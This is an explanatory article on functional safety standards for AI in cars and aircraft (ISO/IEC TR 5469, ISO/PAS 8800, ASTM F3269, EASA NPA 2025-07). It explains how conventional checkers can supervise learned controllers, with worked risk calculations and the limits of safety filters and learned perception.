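Established functional safety standards do not cover artificial intelligence (AI), and some forbid it. Several newer documents address this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes ways to use AI in safety functions or to use safety functions to supervise AI. Its follow-up is ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers cars, and ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications in NPA 2025-07.

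| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | All industries | Published in 2024 |
| TS 22440 | All industries | In development; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds | First edition published in December 2024 |
| F3269 | Aircraft | Current edition published in November 2021 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation in the European Union | Proposal published in November 2025 |

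TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. TS 22440 will set some, and its scope includes conventional safety functions that supervise an AI system, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German description of the project. BSI, the British standards body, says the lack of comprehensive requirements makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

F3269 is the document closest to the Simplex architecture. Aviation engineers normally justify flight software through design-time assurance, which is evidence from requirements, reviews and tests before the first flight. They can rarely provide it for a neural network. F3269 offers run-time assurance as an alternative, in which other components keep the aircraft safe while the unproven function runs. According to ASTM, those components still have to meet design assurance requirements. The 2017 edition applied only to unmanned aircraft.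 Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the thinking behind the revision. They include FAA and Boeing employees, so the approach has some support from both regulators and manufacturers.

EASA's proposal is at an earlier stage. The agency published it on 10 November 2025 and allowed three months for comments, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal is a general framework. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular kinds of aviation. EASA has also written a concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A learned controller that flies an aircraft without human oversight is outside those levels.

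According to *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires AI systems in cars to have supervisory and limiting logic that keeps them within predefined safety limits. This logic may include a backup function that uses no AI. TR 5469 describes similar designs but raises the architects' concern about hard limits. If simple limits are too tight, the learned controller ends up imitating the limiter and no longer adds any benefit. For example, a steering limit that only allows angles within 0.1 degrees of a simple controller's choice would make the neural network almost pointless.

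### How TR 5469 classifies learned components

TR 5469 sorts AI components into levels by what they do in the system. The table applies these levels to the components of a car with an output checker.

| Component | Usage level |
|---|---|
| A monitor model whose alarm brakes the car automatically | A1: part of the safety system, makes automatic decisions |
| A monitor model that only diagnoses faults | A2: part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions |
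| A learned controller that affects how often the checker has to act | C: outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly |
| A learned entertainment program, fully isolated from the controls | D: no effect on the safety function |

(Level B is for AI that engineers use only during development.)

A second scale describes how well engineers can justify the technology. They can justify Class I technology with existing standards, and Class II technology by adding other methods to those standards. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models usually belong to Class II or III.

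At Level D, the existing standards apply to components of every class, and a component may keep learning while in use. At the other levels, a component must stop learning before it enters service, and Class III components have no accepted route to approval.

A learned controller is at Level C rather than Level D, even when a checker is responsible for safety. TR 5469 gives a technique that changes the demand on a safety system as an example of Level C, and a controller changes that demand if it produces more bad commands. The controller's developers therefore still have to justify it, though less strictly than if it were the safety function. A monitor model that can brake the car is at Level A1, so adding one can create more certification work than the controller does.

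### Dividing the safety requirement

Functional safety standards grade requirements by how much risk a function must remove. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, and ISO 26262 grades car electronics from A to D. Higher grades require stronger evidence. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. In the most unequal division, the checker must meet the whole D requirement and the controller needs only ordinary quality management.

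*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) also suggests that in some cases a conventional program can ensure safety by monitoring a learned program, which provides the performance. The group that wrote it included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF.

A formula from Hess and colleagues shows why this is attractive. It calculates the rate of severe harm by multiplying four quantities:

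severe harm per hour = dangerous failures per hour × P(critical event, given a failure) × P(no control, given a critical event) × P(severe harm, given no control)

Suppose a neural network gives a dangerous steering command once per 1,000 hours. One time in ten, something is in the way. In half of those cases, a car without a checker cannot avoid it, and one in five of those collisions causes severe harm. Multiplying these gives one case of severe harm per 100,000 hours. If the target is one per 100 million hours, that rate is 1,000 times too high.

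To demonstrate the target by driving, a company would need about 300 million hours without a case of severe harm. Adding a checker can reduce the third quantity, the chance that the car cannot avoid the danger, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,000. The company then has to show that the network fails no more than once per 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous failure. It also has to show that the checker handles all but 1 in 2,000 critical events, either with a proof or perhaps with about 6,000 simulated events without a miss.

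The network must still meet a failure-rate requirement, though a looser one. If retraining makes it fail once per 100 hours, the car misses its target by a factor of ten even though the checker is unchanged. The calculation also assumes that retraining the network doesn't reduce the checker's coverage, but retraining did reduce it in the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues.

### What independence requires

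The division works only if the controller cannot disable the checker and a single fault is unlikely to make both fail. Meeting the first condition is mostly ordinary engineering. For example, openpilot's checker runs on its own microcontroller, so a crash on the main computer does not stop it. TR 5469 also mentions software barriers that isolate programs on a shared computer.

The second condition is harder to satisfy. Delseny and colleagues list ways to make two learned components differ, and these methods also apply to a learned controller and its monitor model. The last column of the table gives examples of faults that could still cause both to fail.

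| What differs | Faults it helps with | A shared fault that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy examples | Neither set contains low sun |
| Kind of model | Weaknesses of one kind of model | Both learned from the same wrong labels |
| Software framework | Bugs in the framework | Both follow the same mistaken requirement |
| Sensors | Weaknesses with particular inputs | A parked van hides a pedestrian from both |
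| Computer | Hardware failures | Both lose power together |

Delseny and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to show that two learned components are independent. A conventional checker avoids part of the problem, but they point out that engineers generally use machine learning for tasks that no other method performs as well, such as recognising pedestrians.

Testers also need some independence from the developers. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data for each learned component. If developers forget to include images with low sun in the training data, they will probably forget them again when choosing the test images.

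### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Hess and colleagues examine how far safety filters, which make small changes to unsafe commands, can meet the standards. In theory, a filter can eliminate the chance of losing control, but only if engineers know every harmful state and the limits of every disturbance, such as wind, and can measure the machine's state accurately. In practice, they write, a filter can only reduce that chance.

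They also question whether the filter saves much work. One rigorous method of finding the safe states divides each quantity into steps and calculates every combination. With 100 steps each, distance and speed give 10,000 combinations, but six quantities give a trillion. Depending on the machine, certifying the safe states could take as much effort as validating the controller itself. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing overall but leave open by how much. Engineers still have to identify the hazards and define the conditions in which the machine may operate.

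Their analysis assumes perfect knowledge of the obstacles, the assumption that the National Academies' report most undermines. According to the report, learned perception makes significant numbers of errors, partly because it does worse in rare situations. The software that decides whether a car is within its permitted conditions often relies on the same kind of perception. If a braking proof holds only on dry roads and a camera program mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the proof no longer applies, and there is no warning.

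In the steering example, suppose the checker uses a learned component that predicts where a pedestrian will go next with 99% confidence. Even if that figure is right, the pedestrian goes somewhere else 1 time in 100. If the checker cannot prevent a collision in those cases, the chance of losing control is at least 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2,000. Severe harm then occurs at least 20 times as often as the target allows, however simple and well tested the rest of the checker is.

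A novelty detector only partly solves the problem. The National Academies explain that neural networks learn only the features they need for their training task. One network that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If a network learned to tell cars from lorries by height alone, it could treat a low trailer with a long pole sticking out as an ordinary car and raise no alarm.

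The argument for holding the checker to a stricter standard than the controller is strongest when the checker needs only conventional measurements, such as a car's speed or the temperature of cooling water. If the checker has to recognise pedestrians, its perception software must also meet the stricter standard. The National Academies' report concludes that learned components do not currently meet safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy in all their operating conditions.

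Strict requirements for perception are also difficult to write. Delseny and colleagues try to define "pedestrian" and find that a dictionary definition, "person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing it with "person" still leaves the problem of defining a person in terms of pixels. The training data then becomes part of the specification, so the requirement is incomplete wherever the data is.

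A car can partly compensate for uncertain perception by driving more cautiously. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down if it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, which gives its sensors more time to collect data. Slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second also cuts the braking distance from 40 metres to 10, at a deceleration of 5 m/s², so the car can wait longer before it must identify the object.
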